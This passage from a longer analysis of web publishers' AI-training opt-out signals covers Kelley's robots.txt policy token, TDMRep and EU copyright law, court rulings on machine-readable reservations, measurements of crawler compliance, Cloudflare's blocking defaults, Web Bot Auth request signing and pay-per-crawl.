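may_fetch("ExampleBot", "/recipes/soup")            # may the crawler fetch it?
may_fetch("__usage_ai-training", "/recipes/soup")   # may the company train on it?
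```

Unlike the user-agent token, a new directive such as Content-Usage would have no effect until every operator changed its parser, because parsers discard lines they don't recognise. Sasson notes that Google's does. A parser that doesn't recognise the token simply skips the group, as it would skip rules for another company's crawler. The token starts with two underscores as a precaution. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) reports that some parsers match names loosely, and that the prefix makes it unlikely that a real crawler will mistake the group for its own.

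Reusing old parsers has a catch. If no group names a crawler, the parser falls back on the asterisk group, but Kelley's draft forbids this for the token. Consider a site with only these two lines:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /
```

An ordinary parser that looks up the token here would return "no", but under the draft the owner has expressed no preference about training. A company therefore has to make a small change, which is to check that a group names the token before relying on the parser's result.

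The wildcard rule protects companies by keeping a general block on crawlers from counting as a refusal of training. It also protects site owners, because without it a company could treat `Allow: /` in an asterisk group, which many owners wrote long before generative AI, as consent to training. The drawback is that every site has to start over. Kelley told the working group that every robots.txt file published until then expressed no preference under his draft. That includes the millions of files with Cloudflare's `ai-train=no`.

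The token also does not restrict crawling. A training crawler that obeys it may still download every page, so a site that wants to save bandwidth still needs rules for each crawler.

Here is one preference, that search engines may index a site but nobody may train AI on it, in all three forms:

```
# AIPREF's Content-Usage
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n

# Cloudflare's Content Signals
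User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no

# Kelley's policy token
User-Agent: *
Allow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The third version expresses only half of the preference, because its asterisk group lets search engines fetch the pages but the file sets no rules for how they may use them afterwards. An owner could easily put all three versions in one file, so competing formats are a smaller problem for websites than competing cassettes were for video recorder buyers. But each version is useful only if companies read it, and four large companies had already promised to read Kelley's.

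### What the four companies promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the day Kelley submitted the draft, and Kelley told the group's mailing list that Anthropic had started work on it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) collects the four statements.

| Company | Start | Effect of the token | Older controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Refuses training and, by default, grounding in Gemini | Google-Extended stays and overrides the token |
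| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Refuses training only; grounding has a separate setting | NoArchive and NoCache stop counting on 1 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Refuses training only | Rules for GPTBot and its other crawlers stay |
| Anthropic | Work under way, no date | Refuses training | Not addressed in Kelley's announcement |

If a site refuses training through the token, Google will treat it as having blocked Google-Extended, unless the site names Google-Extended in its robots.txt. Gemini's apps would then also stop drawing on the site's pages and linking to them. A publisher can avoid this by adding a group that allows Google-Extended, but Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, so that group would apparently let Google train on the site again. According to Sasson, Google's documentation offers no way to refuse one and keep the other. The token doesn't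 affect the AI summaries in Google's search results, which have their own opt-out.

Microsoft lets sites refuse AI training and AI search grounding separately. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's promise that sites can refuse either or both and remain eligible for Bing's search results. Grounding is allowed by default, and site owners can change the setting for each page. They can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, while refusing the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

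In exchange, Microsoft is retiring NoArchive and NoCache, two page tags that it has accepted as AI opt-outs since 2023. Once it finds either new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags sitewide. A publisher with 10,000 tagged pages who converts 100 of them would lose protection on the other 9,900. Read literally, the rule also applies to a publisher who only adds the shared token to robots.txt. From 15 December, sites that still use the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference with Microsoft to prevent this.

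The four companies have agreed on how to write a preference but not fully on its consequences. The same two lines would remove a news site from Gemini's grounding at Google, but could reopen it to grounding at Microsoft if the site had relied on NoArchive. OpenAI has yet to explain what it will do if a site refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot.

Meta has made no commitment. Its spokesman said only that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). That autumn Meta was rewriting its commercial terms to let it crawl and train AI on the sites of businesses that use its products. It delayed the new terms by a month after publishers jointly objected (Guaglione, 2026, *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*).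 Keller and Thomson expect an explicit agreement to override a machine-readable preference, so terms like these could let even a company that reads the token train on sites that have opted out.

### Reasons and objections

The companies argued that the token saves site owners from writing separate instructions for every AI developer. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* adds that the effort is voluntary, and the company published a post titled *Fair use benefits everyone* the same day. OpenAI evidently wants to offer the opt-out without conceding that it needs permission to train.

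Google gave a more political reason. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, according to the company, publishers, civil society and regulators had asked for an easier way to express preferences about training. Google also said the token fits the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, whose signatories promise to respect robots.txt and similar signals. An agreed signal makes that promise easier to keep and demonstrate.

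Publishers' representatives objected both to the signal and to how the companies introduced it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, said that companies jointly backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also read the draft as allowing training unless a site refuses. Formally, a site without the token has expressed no preference, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do then. But a company that wants data will probably treat that as permission, so Springer is right about the likely effect.

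Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents independent publishers, called the token "window dressing", though he also thought it had some value as one more control. His objection is the more serious point because the companies could get the same pages without reading the token. They have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. A preference in robots.txt covers addresses on the publisher's own site and doesn't apply to copies made by others. If the companies promised to check the original site's token before training on any copy, Bannister's objection would be much weaker.

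Abu-Fadel also reports a count by ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI traffic, of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers over 30 days at more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt, but that is 1.5 million requests, or close to 1,000 a day for each property, and a crawler needs a fresh copy only once every 24 hours. The low percentage therefore reflects how many pages the crawlers read and is not evidence that they ignored the rules.

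Other critics pointed to what the companies had already collected. Bilder's (2026) satirical post, *Bandits Hail Own Historic Pledge To Respect 'Keep Out' Signs On Barns*, compared them to horse thieves who agree to obey signs on barns they have already emptied. O'Shei (2026), in *Robots.txt is not access control*, thought OpenAI's support looked like a way to deny newcomers the access it had enjoyed. The signal would hurt newcomers only if they obeyed it, and the draft doesn't require them to. The argument would be stronger if courts or regulators treated the token as binding, because established companies would keep their old copies while new ones could collect less of the web.

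### A committee that four companies overtook

Farrell and Saloner's hybrid, in which companies negotiate in a committee but any of them may commit on its own, describes much of this contest. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had been active in AIPREF. The committee produced a definition of training that its members could mostly accept, and the companies then chose a format without the committee. The public part of that choice took one day, after nearly two years of discussion.

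In the model, one company commits and the others decide whether to follow. In this contest, the four companies must have coordinated beforehand, and Google told Schwartz that its decision was part of a "shared commitment" with other AI providers. The announcement therefore looks more like the decision of a second, smaller committee with no publishers on it than a market move. Katz and Shapiro warned that such alliances ignore the losses of outsiders.

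The commitments are also much weaker than the irrevocable ones in the model. When the announcements came out, none of the four companies had said it was obeying the token, and OpenAI reserves the right to adapt its practices as the discussions develop. The advertising industry began to back away from its Do Not Track promise within eight months. The token has one advantage over Do Not Track and ACAP, which is that the companies that must obey it chose the format.

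Cooper points out that Kelley's text is an individual draft, one of more than 1,000 that people submit to the IETF each year, and that the working group had not considered it when the companies announced their plans. She thinks the token could still become the de facto standard, whatever the IETF decides, if site owners change their files because the largest AI and search companies read it. The working group could adopt Kelley's draft, fold it into the attachment draft or leave it alone.

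The IETF's November meeting did not make the token a standard. *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 28 November it was still an individual draft without formal status. The meeting could not have settled the question alone, because IETF groups confirm their decisions on the mailing list. Kelley's draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless he renews it. By then Google and Microsoft are due to be reading the token, and the IETF would find it hard to choose a different format, just as it would find it hard to replace MCP.

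### Training first, AI answers later

The token covers only training, and Cooper finds it notable that search has no equivalent, even though the two companies that run nearly all of web search support the token. The definition of search was already provisionally agreed, so they could have let sites write "search: yes; AI training: no" in one simple form. She also observes that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, where models use pages to answer questions.

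Whether publishers lose by settling training first depends on what they could have won by insisting on settling AI answers at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreed training signal is worth 3 to the AI companies, because it reduces their legal risk, and 2 to publishers. A signal for AI answers would leave the companies 5 worse off and publishers 6 better off. The companies would reject a package of both, since it would leave them 2 worse off overall, so publishers do better with a separate deal on training than with no deal.

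Now suppose regulators want a training signal so badly that it is worth 7 to the companies. The companies would accept the package, which leaves them 2 better off and gives publishers 8. If the companies can settle training alone, they keep all 7 and publishers get only 2.

The record of AIPREF favours the first case. The AI use category had disappeared from the vocabulary more than a year before the token, and participants never came close to agreeing on a replacement. Google's remarks about regulators and the European code favour the second, because they suggest that the training signal was worth a good deal to the companies. The first still seems more likely, because answers built from fresh pages are central to what the companies now sell, and a general right to keep pages out of those answers would probably cost them more than the training signal is worth.

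Publishers also have more bargaining power over AI answers than over training, since a company that answers questions about the news needs continued access to their sites. They have less bargaining power with Google, because a site that blocks Googlebot also disappears from Google's search results.

Google may gain the most from the present arrangement. A publisher that uses the token to refuse training also gives up links from Gemini, which is a reason not to refuse. Microsoft, which has a much smaller share of search, has offered publishers a way to refuse training without giving up links. If grounding brings publishers many readers, Google's rule will keep some publishers from using the token, and a low number of refusals in 2027 would then be poor evidence that publishers don't mind training.

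## TDMRep and the European opt-out for text and data mining

In the European Union, a "no training" signal can determine whether copying is lawful, while US courts have yet to settle what legal force it has. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online.

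Suppose the tomato wholesaler publishes its own growing guides. A start-up in Paris may copy them for mining unless the wholesaler has reserved its rights, in which case the start-up needs its permission. A university may copy the guides for research either way, because Article 3 gives research organisations an exception that a reservation cannot remove.

Article 4 therefore gives publishers a reason to want a machine-readable signal, but the directive doesn't name one. The AI Act of 2024 added to the demand by requiring any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. This applies whether or not the company has signed the EU's voluntary code on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

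### How TDMRep states a reservation

French publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) for Article 4 through a W3C community group, which formed in 2021 and released a first version in 2022. The protocol has two fields. `tdm-reservation` is 1 if the owner reserves the rights to text and data mining and 0 if not. `tdm-policy`, which is optional, gives the address of a document with licence terms.

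A site can put the fields in three places, and Quinn (2025) notes that it can mix them and set different rules for different addresses. The wholesaler might write:

```
In the file /.well-known/tdmrep.json:
[
  { "location": "/guides/*",
    "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "ADDRESS-OF-TERMS" },
  { "location": "/catalogue/*",
    "tdm-reservation": 0 }
]

In the HTTP header that comes with a page:
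tdm-reservation: 1
tdm-policy: ADDRESS-OF-TERMS

In the HTML of the page itself:
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
<meta name="tdm-policy" content="ADDRESS-OF-TERMS">
```

PYMNTS, a news site about payments, carries `tdm-reservation: 1`. A mining program that finds this value without a policy should assume it cannot get the rights, but if there is a policy, it should assume that a licence may be available and decide whether to look further (W3C's *Minutes, September 7th, 2021* (2021)).

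Robots.txt can't express any of this. A Disallow line tells named crawlers to stay away from a page, while a reservation leaves the page open to visitors and applies to everyone who wants to mine it, whatever their crawler is called. In slides published by the W3C (2025), the group's chairs stress that TDMRep means "rights reserved" rather than "no", which leaves room to sell permission. Since 2024 publishers have also been able to put the fields inside EPUB and PDF files. This may be the most useful feature for book publishers, because an e-book on a retailer's server has no robots.txt of its own.

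TDMRep's weakness is that its reservation field covers either all text and data mining or none. A newspaper can't use it to refuse AI training while allowing other kinds of analysis. The chairs have sketched a remedy in which the policy document would offer permission to mine for any purpose except AI training, in terms borrowed from AIPREF, the IETF's vocabulary group. A crawler would then have to fetch and interpret a second document written in a licensing language, which is much more work than reading a line of robots.txt. The document could also conflict with the HTTP header, in which case the chairs suggest that the header should take precedence.

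TDMRep is a W3C community group report, which the W3C's members never voted on, although *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (Dinzinger, Heß and Granitzer, 2024) calls it a web standard endorsed by the W3C. When the group released the report in February 2022, Rosenthol (2022), who works at Adobe, asked how it could reasonably expect anyone to implement a document with that status. In a later message, Rosenthol argued that the EU couldn't adopt it into law either, and that the ZIP file format became a common container only after the IETF and ISO had standardised it. Robots.txt is a strong counterexample on adoption, because it spread long before it had any formal status. The legal point is stronger, because European rules on AI treat specifications from standards bodies differently from others.

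According to their slides, the chairs would probably use ISO's fast track to give TDMRep formal status if the need were urgent. Otherwise they would wait for AIPREF to finish its vocabulary, add it to TDMRep, and then apply to the W3C or ISO. In March 2026 members were still following AIPREF's work, and the group was due to discuss storing opt-outs in a decentralised registry (Le Meur, 2026).

### Who uses it and who reads it

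Very few websites use TDMRep. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports a crawl of 3.4 million reachable sites in five countries in October 2026. The crawl found TDMRep files with a reservation on between 1 and 173 domains per country. In every country, more than 93% of opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt lines that name crawlers or on Cloudflare's Content Signals.

| Country | What national law requires for online content | Sites that opt out | Opt-outs set by a vendor's default |
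|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Machine-readable form | 0.70% | 15–20% |
| Hungary | Advance objection in machine-readable form | About 1% | 15–20% |
| Poland | Machine-readable format with metadata | 2.08% | 15–20% |
| Slovakia | No particular form | 2.94% | 71% |
| Czech Republic | Machine-readable means | 3.82% | 78% |

Slovak law requires no particular form for an opt-out and Czech law does, yet the two countries have similar opt-out rates. The likely reason is Shoptet, whose shop software is popular in both. Its default settings allow search and refuse training, and the resulting line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Five countries are too few to isolate the effect of the legal wording, but Shoptet's default settings clearly affected the rates more than any visible difference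 between the statutes.

These rates are probably too low because Lawenda took the site lists from Common Crawl, which mostly misses sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out.

News publishers opt out far more often, but rarely through TDMRep. In a sample of about 500, 38% block OpenAI's GPTBot in robots.txt, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals* by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. Only 4% of those that block GPTBot also post a TDMRep file. IPTC's */.well-known/tdmrep.json* lists six publishers with the file. Four are French, and the others are the Chicago Tribune and IPTC itself. IPTC's *TDMRep* lists nine publishers, or 1.6%, that put the tag in their articles. They are the Chicago Tribune, three French publishers, and five from five different European countries.

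TDMRep's main users are book and science publishers. W3C's *TDMRep Adopters* lists 30 academic publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis, all of which link to a policy. These companies sell licences, so a field that points to their terms is useful to them. Bookwire in Germany and Edigita in Italy add the signal to every EPUB file they distribute, where a crawl of websites doesn't detect it. Finland's publishers' association estimates that 50% to 80% of the country's trade publishers use TDMRep. The list of adopters comes from the group that promotes the protocol.

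The same list names no AI developer that reads the signal, and no large one appears to have promised to. ACAP, the publishers' earlier extension of robots.txt, failed without such support. Unlike ACAP, TDMRep has the advantage that a reservation can make copying unlawful even if no crawler reads it. A publisher therefore gains something from posting one without waiting for AI companies to cooperate, though how much depends on the courts.

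### How courts have read "machine-readable"

In the leading case, Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs for AI training. LAION had downloaded one of his stock photographs from an agency's website to check whether the image matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, banned "automated programs" from downloading or scraping anything on the site.

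The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. It also remarked in passing that a statement in natural language might count as machine-readable. That makes some sense, since a company whose product can process English could presumably use it to read a website's terms. The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais thought the remark contradicted the directive's recitals.

Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and took a narrower view of the opt-out. It accepted that the agency's ban covered what LAION did, although the ban never mentioned text and data mining, but held that it was not machine-readable (CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*). According to the law firm Garrigues, the court's test is whether software can automatically find the reservation, interpret it and apply it reliably.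 Lawenda reports that the judges did not require a particular technology and mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. Because the test depends on what software can do, its result may change as software improves.

LAION also won on the research exception, which no reservation can override. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case in September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The court could decide the case on the research exception alone, without settling what "machine-readable" means.

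DPG Media and other publishers sued HowardsHome, a news monitoring service, and the District Court of Amsterdam held in October 2024 that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient reservation of rights. On that reasoning, a publisher that blocks only GPTBot has not reserved its rights against companies whose crawlers it doesn't list. Among sites that opt out by naming crawlers, the share that name only one company's crawlers ranges from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia. TDMRep avoids this problem because its reservation specifies a use of the content, as Content Signals and the shared training token also do. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine, so the Dutch ruling is better read as a criticism of incomplete lists than of the file format.

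No court has settled whether a default setting counts as a reservation. The directive refers to a reservation by the rightholder, and most Czech opt-outs come from a default that Shoptet chose. The appeal court in Hamburg attributed the agency's reservation to Kneschke, but the agency was acting under a contract with him. A shop owner who never opened the settings page has a weaker claim to have reserved any rights.

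All of these disputes assume that Article 4 covers AI training. If it didn't, developers might need permission for every work, and publishers would have no need to opt out. The first case on the question to reach the EU's Court of Justice is Like Company v Google, which a Hungarian press publisher brought over answers from the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the court that the questions about training are hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained on the publisher's articles. The opinion analyses them anyway and treats training as copying that the exception permits. It deals separately with chatbot answers built from retrieved articles, under the directive's right for press publishers. The judges may disagree or leave training for a later case.

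### The code of practice and the missing list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and any later version the IETF shows to be workable. They also promise to follow other suitable machine-readable protocols. A protocol qualifies if an international or European standards body has adopted it, or if it is widely used and stakeholders have generally agreed on it in an EU-level process.

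TDMRep has no standards body behind it, so it needs the EU-level process. The European Commission ran a consultation from December 2025 to 23 January 2026. It planned to use the responses and an earlier study by the EU's intellectual property office to draw up a first list of opt-out protocols (Open Future, 2026). Workshops were meant to produce general agreement, and the Commission would then review the list at least every two years (SCL, *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*).

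The consultation has not produced a list. It covered seven protocols and found strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary by CEPIC, the trade body for picture agencies. The first workshop met on 2 June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second. In July it said the process was still under way. Lawenda found no published list by October, and on 19 October Creative Commons still complained of "no agreed standard" in *Key Issues* (2026).

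In *Copyright & AI*, published by a technology industry association, De Champris (2026) argues against listing TDMRep because it duplicates robots.txt and lacks balanced governance. The article also calls signals attached to individual files unreliable because people can alter them, websites routinely strip them out, and they can't prove who owns a work. De Champris complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, but the Commission invited the code's signatories, which are AI developers, by default, and this weakens the complaint.

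Metadata can be stripped from an image, but robots.txt covers only the owner's own site. A photographer whose pictures appear on 50 newspaper sites can't edit any of their robots.txt files. Picture agencies therefore want the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata inside the image, the signal CEPIC prefers. Rightholders' preferences differ strongly, and in the tipping model several standards survive under that condition.

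The Commission has also funded a study of a registry that would avoid the choice between sites and files. A rightholder would submit a work, and software would compute a fingerprint from its content. An AI developer would fingerprint each item it had collected and drop any that matched. Pinsent Masons reports that this kind of identification can survive sharing, reformatting and renaming, so it would catch copies on other people's websites. Somebody would still have to check that the person registering a work owns it.

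### What an official list would do

A Commission list of opt-out protocols would move the work of supporting several formats from publishers to AI companies. IPTC's guidelines of March 2026 recommend that publishers use thirteen techniques to express an opt-out, because nobody knows which ones a company or a court will accept. Suppose that 30 companies train general-purpose models and the Commission lists seven protocols. The companies would write 210 pieces of software in total to read the signals, and each of a million publishers could use the protocol that suits it. Multi-homing, or supporting several protocols at once, takes less total work when the side with fewer members does it.

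So a list could make the rival signals work together without making anyone converge on one of them. It might weaken the pressure to converge, since a publisher whose signal already counts has little reason to change it. The list would also need a rule for conflicts, so that a developer knows which signal to follow if Shoptet's default refuses training and the shop's owner adds `tdm-reservation: 0`.

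A legal duty is more likely to work here than the US rule that made agencies buy OSI equipment, because an AI company can read a reservation without waiting for others to adopt the same format.

A list of protocols would probably preserve early choices to some extent. If the Commission removed a protocol, every publisher that relied on it could lose its protection, so the list is more likely to grow than to shrink. A better new format would have to wait for a review while older ones already had legal weight. The damage would be limited, because the code leaves reservations made by other appropriate means in force. Delay is also risky, because IPTC expects that without a formal standard, commercial designs such as Content Signals may become the de facto solution. The shared training token, which the companies announced while the Commission was still looking for agreement, is now the stronger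 candidate. It is placed in robots.txt, the only format the code already names. It is less clear whether Measure 1.3 obliges signatories to follow the token, because the code refers to instructions for crawlers and the token is not the name of any crawler.

The format is unlikely to split between Europe and the rest of the world. Crawlers collect pages from everywhere, the Chicago Tribune already uses TDMRep, and a company that sells one model in every market would find it awkward to honour a signal only for European pages. The signal's legal effect is likely to differ much more. The AI Act applies to a model when a company places it on the EU market, but copyright is territorial, and Szpunar's opinion treats EU protection against training outside the EU as a separate question. An American company may therefore read the same signal as a legal reservation for one purpose and a voluntary request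 for another.

Enforcement will probably matter more than the list. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Companies must also publish summaries of their training data, including the names of their crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of the domains they scraped (for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer). A newspaper that finds its domain there, with a collection period that began after it posted its reservation, has evidence it could never get from its server logs. Small sites outside the top 10% and photographers whose pictures were on someone else's domain learn nothing from the summary.

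## Blocking, signed bots and paid crawling

A reservation of rights may help a publisher in court, but it doesn't stop a crawler from downloading a page. A site owner who wants to keep a crawler out has to either rely on it following robots.txt or use software that refuses its requests.

### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested whether bots follow robots.txt on an institution's own website. Over 40 days, the researchers posted four versions of the file, ranging from no meaningful restrictions to a complete ban on certain bots. They tracked 130 bots that identified themselves and many that didn't, leaving out those that visited fewer than five times under any version. They also ran each file through Google's parser to rule out formatting mistakes as a reason for noncompliance. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some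 kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched robots.txt at all.

The compliance condition predicts the first result, since a crawler gives up more by obeying a stricter rule. The study covers only one institution, though, and its comparison of bot types relies on the names bots send. The comparison can't identify a scraper that poses as an ordinary browser, and it attributes the behavior of an impostor that calls itself GPTBot to OpenAI.

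Measurements across many sites come mostly from companies that sell protection against bots. TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots, reported in *State of the Bots* that about 3% of AI bot requests went against robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reports that by August 2026 TollBit found 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reaching addresses that sites had disallowed. TollBit's sales depend on publishers believing that robots.txt is not enough, and its customers are probably sites that crawlers particularly want to read, so the direction of the trend is more believable than the exact level.

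Some of this is open disagreement about whether robots.txt covers pages fetched at a user's request. *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-User, the bot that opens pages when a ChatGPT user's request calls for them, bypassed robots.txt on 54% of the pages checked on European sites, more often than the other bots tracked. OpenAI had removed its promise of compliance from the bot's description in December 2025, reasoning that a fetch a user asks for is not automated crawling. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) points to the same documentation. Anthropic took the opposite view in February 2026 and committed all three of its bots to robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

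Other cases are harder to defend. In August 2025 Cloudflare documented that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared bots and rotating networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler (*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a rival to robots.txt, recounts the episode). Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Sites that block AI crawlers are hard to count. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked 10,000 leading sites in November 2026 and first reported that 25.2% blocked GPTBot. That figure wrongly counted 715 sites as blocking every crawler because their servers refused requests for robots.txt. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may fetch anything from such a site. The corrected share is 16.8% of the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt AnswerIndex could read, and only 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Many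 of the 715 probably run software that turns away unknown programs, so a strict defence can leave a site with no stated preference about crawling.

### Cloudflare's changing defaults

Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly relay traffic between websites and their visitors. They can refuse a crawler before its request reaches the site, usually by returning status code 403 (Forbidden). Cloudflare relays traffic for more than 20% of the web, and many site owners never change its default settings, so those defaults determine which crawlers can reach many sites. In December 2024 it launched a tool that turns a site's robots.txt rules into firewall rules.

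| Date | What Cloudflare did | Default for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Offered a one-click block on AI crawlers | No block |
| July 2025 | Changed the default | Blocks training crawlers |
| 1 July 2026 | Split AI traffic into Search, Agent and Training | Planned for September: block Training and Agent on pages with ads |
| 21 August 2026 | Began writing robots.txt from each site's settings | Planned: refuse training on ad-funded sites only |
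| 15 September 2026 | Added "Disallow AI Training" | Ad-funded sites refuse training and block Agent on pages with ads; other sites allow everything |

The three categories describe what a bot does with a page. Search bots store it to answer questions later, Agent bots act for a person in real time, and Training bots use it to build a model. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules* that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page, so Cloudflare meant to keep away the bots that would replace that person.

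The rule that took effect on 15 September was milder than the July plan. Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, a guide for online shops, reports that new customers now choose between the two presets in the last row of the table. A new site without ads therefore starts with less protection than it would have in July 2025. Existing sites with the old AI block switched on moved to the ad-funded settings, and those with it off now allow all three categories.

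The August change addressed sites whose robots.txt and firewall disagreed. Lee writes in *Say it once* that some crawlers treat the mismatch as a reason to ignore the stated preference or try to get around the block. Cloudflare's software now adds the names of the relevant bots to robots.txt and updates the list as new ones appear. This would also fix the incomplete lists that the Amsterdam court found insufficient.

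### Crawlers that search and train at once

Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot collect pages for a search index and for AI training in the same request, so a firewall cannot allow one use and block the other. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that such mixed-use crawlers make up over 36% of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network. They also estimate that Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic, so few publishers can accept the loss of traffic that would come from blocking Googlebot.

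Cloudflare's July plan would have applied the strictest relevant rule to these crawlers. A site that blocked training would have blocked Googlebot too, unless its owner opted out before September. In August Cloudflare offered operators a way to avoid this by meeting four conditions:

- The crawler respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
- Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
- The operator shows owners which pages it made available for training, along with figures on search results.
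- The operator can show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

On 15 September Cloudflare dropped the planned block and labelled the three companies' crawlers "Accountable". If a site chooses Disallow AI Training, Cloudflare blocks the training-only crawlers of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It lets the Accountable crawlers in but asks them through robots.txt not to train on the site's content. If the site chooses Block, Cloudflare keeps all of these crawlers out, and the site can drop out of Google's results.

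Compliance is thus voluntary again for the largest crawlers. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, notes that Bing will not support the robots.txt rule until early 2027, so Microsoft received the label before its crawler met the first condition. Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs.

The threat may still have had some effect, since Microsoft now has a deadline. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority deserves some of the credit for Google's changes. On 3 June 2026 it imposed its first binding conduct requirement on how Google treats publishers, and the same day Google began testing a way for sites to opt out of its AI summaries. The main obligations took legal force on 3 December, and controls for individual pages are due in March 2027.

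### How a bot signs its requests

Cloudflare can block GPTBot only if it can identify GPTBot's requests. Site owners used to check a bot's name against a list of network addresses that its operator published, but addresses change, and many customers of a cloud provider can share the same address. Web Bot Auth replaces the list with a cryptographic signature, using an existing IETF standard for signing HTTP messages.

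The operator first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website. When the bot visits the tomato wholesaler, it adds three lines to its request:

```
GET /catalogue/tomatoes
Signature-Agent: "ADDRESS-OF-OPERATOR"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;
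    keyid="KEY-FINGERPRINT";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:SIGNATURE:
```

`Signature-Agent` points the wholesaler to the public key. `Signature-Input` lists what the bot signed, here the wholesaler's domain (`@authority`) and the operator's address, and gives the period during which the signature is valid. The last line is the signature, which only the holder of the private key could have made.

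The wholesaler's server, or a network company acting for it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits. It reassembles the signed text from the request and checks it against the signature. If anyone has changed the text, the check fails. The text includes the wholesaler's domain, so a dishonest site can't reuse the signature to impersonate the bot elsewhere. In this example, a stolen signature also stops working after five minutes.

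A signature also makes a bot easier to block, so operators will sign only if sites treat identified bots better than anonymous ones, and sites have little reason to check signatures until many bots send them. A network company can break this deadlock by checking signatures for all its customers at once. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025.

The IETF chartered a working group in 2025 to standardize Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare engineers had drafted with others. The standard is meant to let bots prove their identity, while each site still decides which bots to admit. Software adoption has moved faster than formal approval, as it did for robots.txt. Unlike a training opt-out, Web Bot Auth gives bot operators little reason to hold out for their own design, since a bot gains nothing from a signature that sites can't read. That makes it a better candidate for convergence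 than the payment schemes.

### Charging for each page

HTTP has long had a status code, 402 (Payment Required), that websites hardly ever used. In July 2025 Cloudflare built pay per crawl on it, in a private beta. The owner sets one price for the whole site and chooses for each crawler whether to admit it free, charge it or block it. A crawler that hasn't offered to pay receives a short reply instead of the page:

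```
HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01
```

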